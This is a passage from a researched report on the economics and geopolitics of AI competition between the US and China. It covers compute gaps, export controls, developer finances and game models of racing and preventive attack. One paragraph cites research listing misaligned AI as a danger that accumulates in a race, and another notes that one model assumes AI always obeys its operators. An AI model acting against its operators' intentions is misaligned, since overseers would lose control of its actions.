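This calculation also seems not to match the equation that uses it. The calculation estimates how much x would grow in a year, but the model multiplies λx by x. The two agree only when x is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When x is 3, the model makes the gap grow three times as fast as the estimate supports. This probably inflates the number of extreme runs, since their gaps are large.

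Recent history doesn't suggest a λx near the top of the range. At 0.5, a technology gap would grow to about four and a half times its size in three years if nothing else affected it. The measured lag between American and Chinese models has not grown nearly that much since 2023, though people rather than AI did most of the research in that period.

Other assumptions may favour the follower. Sytsma based the range for λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. China may need much longer, because it can't buy the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips. If a hardware gap shrank by only 4% a year and μ were 0.05, the leader would add to the gap faster than the follower could close it. In the model, the leader would then stay ahead however fast its techniques leaked, although the gap might widen very slowly. The 5% figure could therefore be too low if controls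 on chipmaking equipment work.

The feedback from deployment is even more uncertain. Sytsma says there is no precedent from which to estimate β or ρ and lets each take any value from 0 to 1. By this reference's calculation, about 86% of the draws without self-reinforcing technology satisfy the condition for the development flywheel, so nearly all of them would diverge if chips were unlimited. Many converge mainly because hardware is scarce. Evidence that companies learn little from having more users would make convergence much more likely.

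The model leaves out third countries, which could sell chips to the follower or ally with it. It also leaves out most trade, so the follower can't get richer by buying the leader's AI, though Davidson expects it would. The model assumes that neither bloc attacks the other and that AI always does what its operators want. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, a gap that grows without limit in the model might instead level off at a very large size.

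The model compares the blocs' incomes without tracking how rich either one is, so a government couldn't infer from even a hundredfold gap how much its country had gained. The follower could be growing quickly and still fall behind. The gap might matter a great deal for military power, but Sytsma explicitly makes no claim about whether the leader could use it to control the follower.

### How far behind China is in chips

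The hardware gap between the United States and China is much larger than the gap between their models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images, worked out how much power its computers could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips the company had probably installed.

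They concluded that the Horinger site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these are about as powerful as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power, though the true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has about 7% of the computing power of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and would have only about 12% even at the top of that range.

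The world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's Horinger data centre reached that size two years later. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Horinger is growing much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

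Comparing two sites doesn't show how much computing power each country has, because China could have more medium-sized sites. Cottier and Bye also think two others may match or slightly exceed Horinger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems worldwide, puts the US share of their total performance at about 75% and China's at about 15%.

The ratio could get worse for China, because the gap in new chips is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia's chips will provide about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei's. Huawei makes fewer chips, and each is less powerful. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of this memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories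 make more, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from about three times to nine over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its chips would provide only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China is therefore unlikely to supply other followers with many chips in the near future, which helps the United States keep its lead over them too.

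### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

Chinese companies are nevertheless learning to get more from scarce hardware by processing many requests together and dividing the work of answering them between different machines. SemiAnalysis reported earlier that DeepSeek still answered most of its users' requests on Western chips and that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model.

By December 2026, DeepSeek had said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Answering users' requests is easier to move to new hardware than training, which usually needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks without serious faults. But Chinese companies are trying to train models on domestic chips too. The delivery company Meituan claims to have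 trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the new site would have roughly Horinger's current capacity. That would be a large increase for DeepSeek but would still leave it far behind the biggest American sites.

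### Export controls and rented chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, though not consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

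Until that month, Chinese companies could legally use advanced American chips by renting them in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 907,000 Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 have about as much computing power as 690,000 H100s. Chinese companies may therefore have rented more computing power abroad than they had at home from Huawei's main chip.

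The licensing rule that took effect on 19 November closes this loophole, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The rule applies once a data centre provides Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger's capacity. This figure is converted from the threshold Morrison Foerster gives in the government's unit of chip performance. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

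The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. A company could try to pass off training a language model as work on one of these systems. It could also rent chips through a firm that hides its Chinese ownership. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't enforce its restrictions without something like a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers. The 2026 rule does require data centres to check who owns and controls their customers.

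The rule has already affected some companies. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot AI got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that those chips were vital for training Kimi K3. Moonshot has since abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The near-parity that some commentators saw in Kimi K3 in July therefore depended partly on American hardware. Models from 2027 should give a better idea of what Chinese companies can do without that hardware.

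China's government has also contributed to the gap. Parekh cites a New York Times report that Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy domestic ones. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China. Beijing apparently accepts slower progress now to build a chip industry that the United States can't cut off. That would make sense if it expects the competition to last for decades.

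American policy could easily change again. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have roughly 37 times Horinger's capacity. A state that relies on export controls to preserve its lead has to maintain them under successive governments while its own companies lobby to sell.

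### Electricity and packaging

China's main advantage in hardware is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States. China needs that electricity partly because its chips are inefficient. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws around 130 kilowatts, or about 0.7 per H100-equivalent. Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

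The International Energy Agency reported in November that delays in connecting data centres to the grid were limiting their growth, as were shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished unit. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the projects planned in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support, and companies won't build all of them.

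These limits make it harder for the leader to extend its lead by reinvesting. In Sytsma's model, higher income turns into more hardware at a constant rate, however much hardware the leader already has. In practice, a company with unlimited money might still wait years for a grid connection. If American growth slowed for this reason while China's factories kept improving, the hardware gap could narrow even without a breakthrough in Chinese chips. The gap could also widen, since better AI might help the leader design more efficient chips or build power stations faster.

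### Better algorithms

The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 60,000 chips to train this year would take 10,000 next year and fewer than 2,000 the year after.

This helps a follower that has few chips but learns the new algorithms. If the leader has R times as much computing power, the follower needs ln(R) / ln(6) years of algorithmic progress to match what the leader can do now:

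| Leader's advantage in computing power | Time for the follower to match the leader's present level |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months |
| 5 times | 11 months |
| 14 times | 18 months |
| 25 times | 22 months |

The table assumes that the follower's computing power stays the same and that it gets each new algorithm as soon as the leader does. Under these assumptions, a 25-fold advantage in computing power gives a lead of less than two years. The best Chinese models have been four to eight months behind, a shorter lag than a fivefold disadvantage in computing power would suggest. Distillation and rented chips probably explain some of the difference. Also, no leading company uses all of its chips to train a single model.

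Training runs may also be smaller than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and public estimates had typically been too high.

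Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks if it ran at a third of its rated speed for low-precision arithmetic, or in about six weeks at the higher precision that developers often use for training. A site with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity is therefore large enough to train a model on the scale of most of this year's Claude models. If a Chinese company with access to such a site can't produce an equally good model, the main reason is probably its algorithms, data or experience, or a lack of computing power for experiments before the final training run.

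Those experiments take a lot of computing power, because researchers have to test many ideas that don't work. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower can get by with much less of it by copying what worked, as DeepSeek did with o1, but only if it can find out what worked. The leader's advantage in chips is therefore more valuable when its methods stay secret.

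Better algorithms also help the leader do more with the chips it has. Suppose the leader has 1.4 million chips, the follower has 100,000, and each copy of an AI worker needs ten. The leader can run 140,000 copies and the follower 10,000. If both then adopt an algorithm that is six times as efficient, the leader can run 840,000 copies and the follower 60,000. The follower can do things it couldn't do before, but the leader still has 14 times as many copies. Sytsma points out in discussing DeepSeek that a company can close a gap in capability through efficiency without closing the gap in infrastructure.

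The fourteenfold difference matters most for work that needs many copies of an AI. A government that wants an AI to find a single way into an enemy's network may need only a few thousand copies, which it can soon run even on poor chips. But if it wants AI to do most of the work in its economy, it needs as many copies as it can run, so a shortage of chips would directly limit its output. Computing power therefore does more to preserve an economic lead than to stop a rival from acquiring any particular weapon or skill.

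The difference would matter most if AI systems took over AI research. A leader with 14 times as many chips could run 14 times as many AI researchers, and their discoveries could make its technology lead grow by itself, as in the runs where Sytsma's λx is positive. But 14 times as many researchers wouldn't make 14 times as many discoveries, because many would pursue the same ideas or wait for the same experiments to finish. If output grew with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, the leader would make discoveries less than four times as fast as the follower. The follower could still keep up if it obtained about three quarters of the leader's discoveries.

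## Who has been paid for AI so far

If computing power is the part of AI that its owners can best keep to themselves, the companies that sell it should earn more than the companies that develop models, and so far they have earned far more. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia made $65.3 billion in profit on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). From July to September, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion, and both made operating losses.

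| Company | What it mainly sells | Quarterly revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips and related equipment | $115.8bn | $65.3bn net profit |
| Anthropic | Access to models | $17.0bn | $0.6bn operating loss |
| OpenAI | Access to models | $10.0bn | $10.9bn adjusted operating loss |

Anthropic published its results because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it told investors, which Dina (2026) summarises in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The two companies' revenues aren't fully comparable because Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

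### From the customer to the chip maker

Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing power and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.51 in early 2025 but up from 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The increase came mainly from $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, notes that this spending includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic earns on each sale.

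Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%, excluding the cost of employees' shares and charitable donations. A developer with some of the best models can therefore roughly cover its costs, but when chips are scarce, some of its earnings go to those who rent out chips.

Amazon and Google profit from Anthropic by renting it computing power, reselling its models and owning some of its shares. Partners such as these handled about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's accounts as showing that Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That was more than four times Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. The gain is on paper and depends on investors continuing to expect large profits.

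Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with roughly half due before 2031. Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue by the end of September. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's position is close to the weak one Teece described, in which an innovator depends on scarce assets that other companies own.

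Nvidia's sales to data centres were four times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. More than half of those sales, $60.1 billion, were to the largest cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The buyers will use the chips for several years, and some of the chips run services such as Google's search engine, so revenue from AI models doesn't have to match chip sales now. But much of the money Nvidia has earned comes from cloud companies and investors who expect AI to make money later, and they could be wrong.

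### How fast prices have fallen

Developers usually charge by the million *tokens*, pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Stanford University's AI Index found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold.

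Prices for the best models have fallen much less. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models also produce many more tokens while working through a problem, so a hard task can cost more than it used to. A developer can evidently charge a high price for an ability nobody else offers, but only for the months it takes others to catch up.

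Prices would have fallen somewhat without competition, because better algorithms and chips make models cheaper to run, but competition forces sellers to pass on more of the savings. The effect is strongest for open-weight models, because any company with enough chips can offer them, which pushes the price towards the cost of running them. For example, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of competition on prices from that of lower costs.

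Anthropic's accounts suggest that competition has hurt the strongest sellers only a little so far. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, and total revenue still grew by 47%. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in the same period and also grew by almost half.

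Customers do switch, however. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 instead of relying entirely on Claude. A developer also gives its customers a reason to switch when it competes with them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic started offering a competing legal product.

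### What users gain beyond what they pay

*Consumer surplus* is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. It could be large for AI, because most chatbot users pay nothing. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so OpenAI's $10 billion of quarterly revenue comes to about $3 a month per user, including everything businesses paid.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the surplus by offering Americans a choice between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a payment. They varied the payment to find the amount at which each person would agree to stop, which averaged $98 a month. For about 82 million American users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, while the leading sellers earned about $7 billion from them. Stanford's AI Index put the surplus at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

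People can easily exaggerate when they don't have to act on their answers. In an earlier study of Facebook, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers therefore told participants that the researchers would carry out one in every 200 choices and pay those people only if they stayed off the site. This gives participants a reason to answer honestly, but it doesn't help them predict what a month without the product would be like. People also usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

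The result also depends on what everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok alone for four weeks, but on average would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. If students similarly want a lot of money to give up AI mainly because their classmates would still have it, the $98 average would overstate what students gain as a group.

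No single company could charge users the full $98 either, because that is the value of having any generative AI at all. A user who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude. So the estimates are good evidence that users keep a large surplus, but the exact amounts are uncertain.

Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create fits AI badly so far. Nvidia's profit is about $260 billion a year. If that were 2.2% of the value of AI, the total would be almost $12 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of the world's output, and nobody has found gains close to that size. The mismatch is probably partly because most of the gains will come later and partly because Nvidia is keeping a far larger share than innovators usually do.

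Companies that use AI report much smaller effects. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents attributed any change in operating profit to AI, and most of those put it below 5%. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for a paper published in February 2026. More than 80% said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

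Consumer surplus can be large even if profits change little. The accounting firm PwC, for example, reports using Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. If every insurer does the same, competition will give customers faster decisions without giving any insurer a lasting extra profit. People also use chatbots at home, which would not appear in any employer's accounts. But AI may have changed little in most companies by the time executives answered. The productivity results suggest this, because a company that passes its savings on to customers should still notice that it is more productive.

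### Dividing the gains from one service

This example, with invented numbers, shows how competition changes the seller's share. A company offers an AI service that reviews contracts to 100 law firms, each with one contract. Fifty firms would save $100 each by using it, and the other 50, whose contracts are simpler, would save $40 each. The seller spends $10 on computing power for each review, so the greatest possible gain is 50 × $90 plus 50 × $30, or $6,000.

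If several companies offer equally good services, competition pushes the price down to $10 and the law firms keep the whole $6,000. If one company's service competes only with an open-weight model that also costs $10 but saves each firm 70% as much, the company can charge firms with complicated contracts almost $40, because its service saves them $30 more. Firms with simple contracts will use the open-weight model. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same price earns the most by charging almost $100 and losing the firms with simple contracts.

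| Market | Price of the best service | Seller's profit | Law firms' gain | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several equal sellers | $10 | $0 | $6,000 | 0% |
| One better seller and an open-weight rival | $40 | $1,500 | $3,900 | 28% |
| Monopoly with one price | $100 | $4,500 | $0 | 100% |
| Monopoly with separate prices | $100 and $40 | $6,000 | $0 | 100% |

The open-weight model limits the seller's profit even though half the firms never use it. If the open-weight model improved until it saved firms 90% as much as the better service, the seller's profit would fall from $1,500 to $500, and its share of the gains would fall to about 9%. A seller whose technology is only slightly better than its rivals' can therefore earn very little from a service that is highly valuable to its customers.

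Suppose also that all the seller's shareholders live in its home country, and that a quarter of the law firms are there, with the same mix of contracts as the rest. With several equal sellers, the home country gets $1,500 of the gains and foreigners get $4,500. With a monopoly that charges one price, the home country gets $4,500 and foreigners get nothing. The home country gains $3,000, which is less than the $4,500 foreigners lose, because the monopolist's price stops half the firms from using the service.

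### How a state collects its share

Governments can collect money from AI mainly through taxes, and this usually works better when companies sell abroad. At a tax rate of about 17%, close to what Nvidia has reported in recent years, income tax on its profit for the quarter would be about $13 billion. Developers that lose money pay little tax on profits, but their employees pay income tax. Countries without leading AI companies can also collect sales taxes when people there buy AI services.

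A state that controls exports can charge for permission to sell. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The government could demand a share only because it had the power to block the sales, but it would have received nothing if it had blocked them.

Governments can own part of the AI industry without excluding others from it. The US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and foreign governments already own parts of American AI companies. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC was one of two lead investors in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, in which MGX of Abu Dhabi and Singapore's Temasek also took part. By late May, shares bought in that round were worth roughly 2.4 times their purchase price on paper. These states can gain from American leadership in AI without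 having a leading model of their own.

Owning shares doesn't necessarily give a state any control over the technology. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust can elect most of the board. To decide who could use the models, a government would have to rely mainly on its legal powers over the company.

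Preferential access requires excluding others, at least for a time. A state could give its own agencies or companies a model before foreigners get it, as happened with Mythos. This head start is worth most in the directly competitive uses Leicht described, and little in ordinary ones such as drafting documents.

Military advantage depends even more on excluding others, because a better weapon is worth much less if the enemy has it too. But a state can share the technology with allies and still benefit, and it can build secret military applications on widely sold models. Company accounts don't measure this value, so they can't show how much a government would be willing to pay for it.

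### Which countries receive the gains

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That share understates how widely the benefits spread, because people in many countries use free chatbots or open-weight models that bring in little or no revenue. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States.

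AI's clearest effect on output so far has come from building the hardware, and much of that happens outside the United States, which has the best models. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8% in 2025, largely because of chip and server exports. The Korean company SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory used in AI chips, earned an operating profit of almost half its revenue that year. The United States gained from Nvidia's profits and from building data centres, but it imported much of the equipment in them. Gains from using AI in ordinary businesses are still too small or too recent to compare reliably between countries.

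### If a government withheld its best models

A government that kept its best models for domestic use would give up foreign revenue, which these companies compete for everywhere they can. If a third of Anthropic's sales were still foreign in 2026, a ban on foreign sales would have cost it about $11 billion in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic can't cancel most of its spending commitments, so the government would have to subsidise the company or accept that it would build less computing power.

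Excluding a customer costs a company less while chips are scarce than it would once supply catches up with demand, because the company can use the capacity to serve someone else. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter even though its forecast assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

In the contract-review example, the leading country would receive at most $1,500 if it kept the service at home, the same amount it received when several companies competed to sell the service everywhere. Foreign law firms would lose $4,500 if they had no alternative. The country would gain economically only if its law firms used their advantage to take business from foreign ones, or if it could use the threat of exclusion to get something else it wanted.

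## Whether a smaller prize weakens the motive for preventive attack

A government that would gain little economically by keeping its best AI models to itself would also gain little economically by destroying a rival's. A smaller prize should therefore make preventive attack less attractive, other things being equal. But a government might also attack because it expects to lose its lead or fears what a stronger rival would do to it, and a smaller prize has a less straightforward effect on those motives.

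### When coming second is almost as good

In the race model by Abraham and colleagues, a country's motive to accelerate depends on A − B, the difference in payoff between coming first and coming second. Diffusion narrows that difference because the winner keeps less and the loser gets more.

In the earlier example, shrinking the prize from 1,600 to 91 made restraint possible, because accelerating would gain only about 18 and cause damage of 100. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will suffer the damage anyway, so it does better to accelerate too and gain the 18. Two governments could therefore still race, even if both thought the prize nearly worthless, because each expected the other to.

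Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is a country's payoff per round when both keep to the normal pace, and F is its payoff per round from accelerating alone. As before, c is the damage both countries suffer if either accelerates, set at 100, and x is a cautious country's chance of beating a rival that accelerates, set at 0.3. If the prize, A − B, is 1,600, restraint lasts only if C exceeds F by at least 24 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and by at least 220 when the chance is 50%. If the prize is 91, restraint lasts even if F exceeds C by 9 at a 10% chance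 of AGI, or by about 80 at a 50% chance. So as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in a given round, restraint becomes harder to sustain if the prize is large and easier if it is small.

The model covers racing rather than attacking, but similar arithmetic applies. An attack that raises a state's chance of coming first by q gains q(A − B), minus whatever the state expects to lose from the attack and any retaliation. With invented figures:

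| Action | Increase in the chance of coming first | Expected cost | Net gain if A − B is 1,600 | Net gain if A − B is 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 5 points | 3 | 77 | 2 |
| Limited missile strike | 20 points | 150 | 170 | −132 |
| Major war | 30 points | 1,000 | −520 | −973 |

The smaller difference changes only the decision about the missile strike. A major war would do the attacker too much harm to be worthwhile either way, and sabotage has so little downside that almost any prize would justify it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller similarly points out that a state has little reason not to try an attack with very little downside, even if it will probably fail. Some ways of attacking AI programmes, such as hacking, need only small investments. Evidence that nobody can monopolise AI should therefore reduce the danger of missile strikes more than the danger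 of sabotage.

A smaller prize also makes the shared danger c relatively more important. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends game models of the race to include accumulating dangers, such as misuse and misaligned AI, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. But if the leading states cooperated to stop AGI from spreading, they would also prolong their joint lead, and the states they shut out would have more to fear from it.

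### A leader that expects rivals to catch up

The race model ends when one country gets AGI, so it can't represent that country attacking afterwards to remain the only one with AGI. Burdette and Demelash consider this the more likely kind of preventive war, though still unlikely. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the final version of their study, bases that judgement on three scenarios for preventive military action.

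Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in the study:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a conflict in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger

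The danger of preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. This seems to support the view that a smaller prize means less danger, although a leader has no reason to attack to preserve a monopoly that would last anyway. A leader is most tempted to attack if it expects to lose its monopoly unless it does.

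The formula for the prize can show how large this temptation might be. The leader in the earlier example whose advantage erodes by 50% a year has a prize worth 91. Suppose an attack pauses the erosion, which then resumes at the old rate.

| Effect of the attack on rivals | Leader's prize afterwards | Gain from attacking, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 0 |
| Delays them by one year | 165 | 74 |
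| Delays them by five years | 425 | 334 |
| Stops them permanently | 1,600 | 1,509 |

The leader in this example has a small prize and possibly a strong motive to attack. Diffusion creates the motive by threatening the lead, but it also limits what an attack can achieve. Missiles can destroy a data centre, but the rival's researchers will still know how to train models, and the rival will probably have copies of its models elsewhere. A trillion-parameter model fits on an ordinary external disk, and many open-weight models are already on computers worldwide.

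Suppose an attack destroyed three quarters of a rival's chips. If algorithms kept becoming six times as efficient each year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, then after about nine months the rival could do as much with the remaining quarter as it could with all its chips before the attack. It would still be further behind the leader than before. An attack on chip factories would probably cause a longer delay, particularly in China, which can't easily replace foreign lithography machines. To stop rivals for good, the leader would have to keep attacking as they rebuilt, and attack any other country that caught up.

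A leader that already had AGI might expect it to make its own attack more effective and retaliation weaker. That would help explain why Burdette and Demelash think a monopolist is more likely to start a war than a state trying to prevent a monopoly. The monopolist would also know that AGI was real, while a state that attacked earlier would be acting on a forecast.

The risk also depends on how quickly the leader can put AGI to use. Clark reads the study as showing that slow adoption in the economy and the armed forces lowers the risk, because states that are behind think they have time to catch up. Slow adoption should calm the leader too, because a leader that adopts AGI more slowly than rivals copy it never has much of a monopoly to defend. If rivals need a year to copy AGI and the leader needs only two months to adopt it, the leader will have a large military advantage for most of that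 year and know roughly when it will end. Rapid adoption combined with rapid copying therefore seems to create the most dangerous incentives for a leader, even though the prize may be small.

The closest precedent, the American atomic monopoly, is only partly reassuring. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve the monopoly, but American officials expected it to last several years longer than it did, so they never had to decide what to do in its last few months.

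Even a low risk of war could become substantial if the temptation to attack returned repeatedly. A 1% chance of war each year would add up to almost 10% over ten years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the risks of a race can arise at different stages, including long after somebody has built AGI.

### A follower's fear of subjection

Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so a country that comes second still gains something as AGI spreads. Suppose the country that comes first gets 1,000 and the other gets 909, a difference of 91. If the leader instead used its few years of superiority to disarm the follower and dictate terms to it, the follower might lose 900, and the difference for it between coming first and second would be 1,900. In the example above, a missile strike would then give the follower a net gain of 230, even if the leader would get almost nothing out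 of ruling it.

Diffusion therefore reassures a follower only if it expects the leader to leave it alone long enough to catch up. If Fearon is right that nobody can safely conquer a state with a well-protected nuclear arsenal, China and the United States can both expect to be left alone. But Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. So better-protected nuclear weapons may do more to prevent such an attack than evidence about profits from AI would.

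A follower that believes the leader's advantage will compound also has a reason to act early. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower's countermeasures worked better while the income gap was still small. But the follower has the least evidence early on that the gap will become large.

### A follower that hopes to copy

A follower may have good reason to protect the leader's programme. If China pursued what Mueller calls a "fast follower" strategy, letting American companies reach AGI first and then copying them, attacking their laboratories would destroy research it hoped to acquire.

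With the same numbers, suppose China expected to get 909 by copying, and an attack would delay AGI everywhere by five years. At a discount rate of 5%, the delay alone would reduce the value to China by about 200. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second could even be better than coming first, for example if the follower avoids the leader's mistakes. If B were larger than A, neither country would want to stop the other.

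China's leaders may well think this way. Mazarr, a RAND analyst, writes in the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports of official Chinese views describe a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best models. The same reports mention open models as a long-term source of global influence. These are outsiders' accounts of what officials think, but they are consistent with Chinese companies' use of distillation and rented American chips.

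The fast-follower strategy gives a country a reason not to attack the leader only while it can copy the leader's advances. American measures against distillation, tighter security and restrictions on rented chips all reduce what China can expect to gain from American progress. If they stopped all copying, an attack on American laboratories would no longer deprive China of advances it could copy. The measures could still be worthwhile, especially if they kept dangerous capabilities from terrorists, but a government that uses them to enlarge its lead should weigh the higher risk of attack against the benefits of holding that lead.

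A leader could also deliberately give a follower more to lose. Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements and greater transparency among the ways to make peace more attractive than attack. Sharing would reduce the leader's prize, so a leader that expected to keep only a small one would give up less by sharing. The leader would also have to convince the follower that it wouldn't stop sharing as soon as it had a decisive advantage.

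### What decision-makers believe

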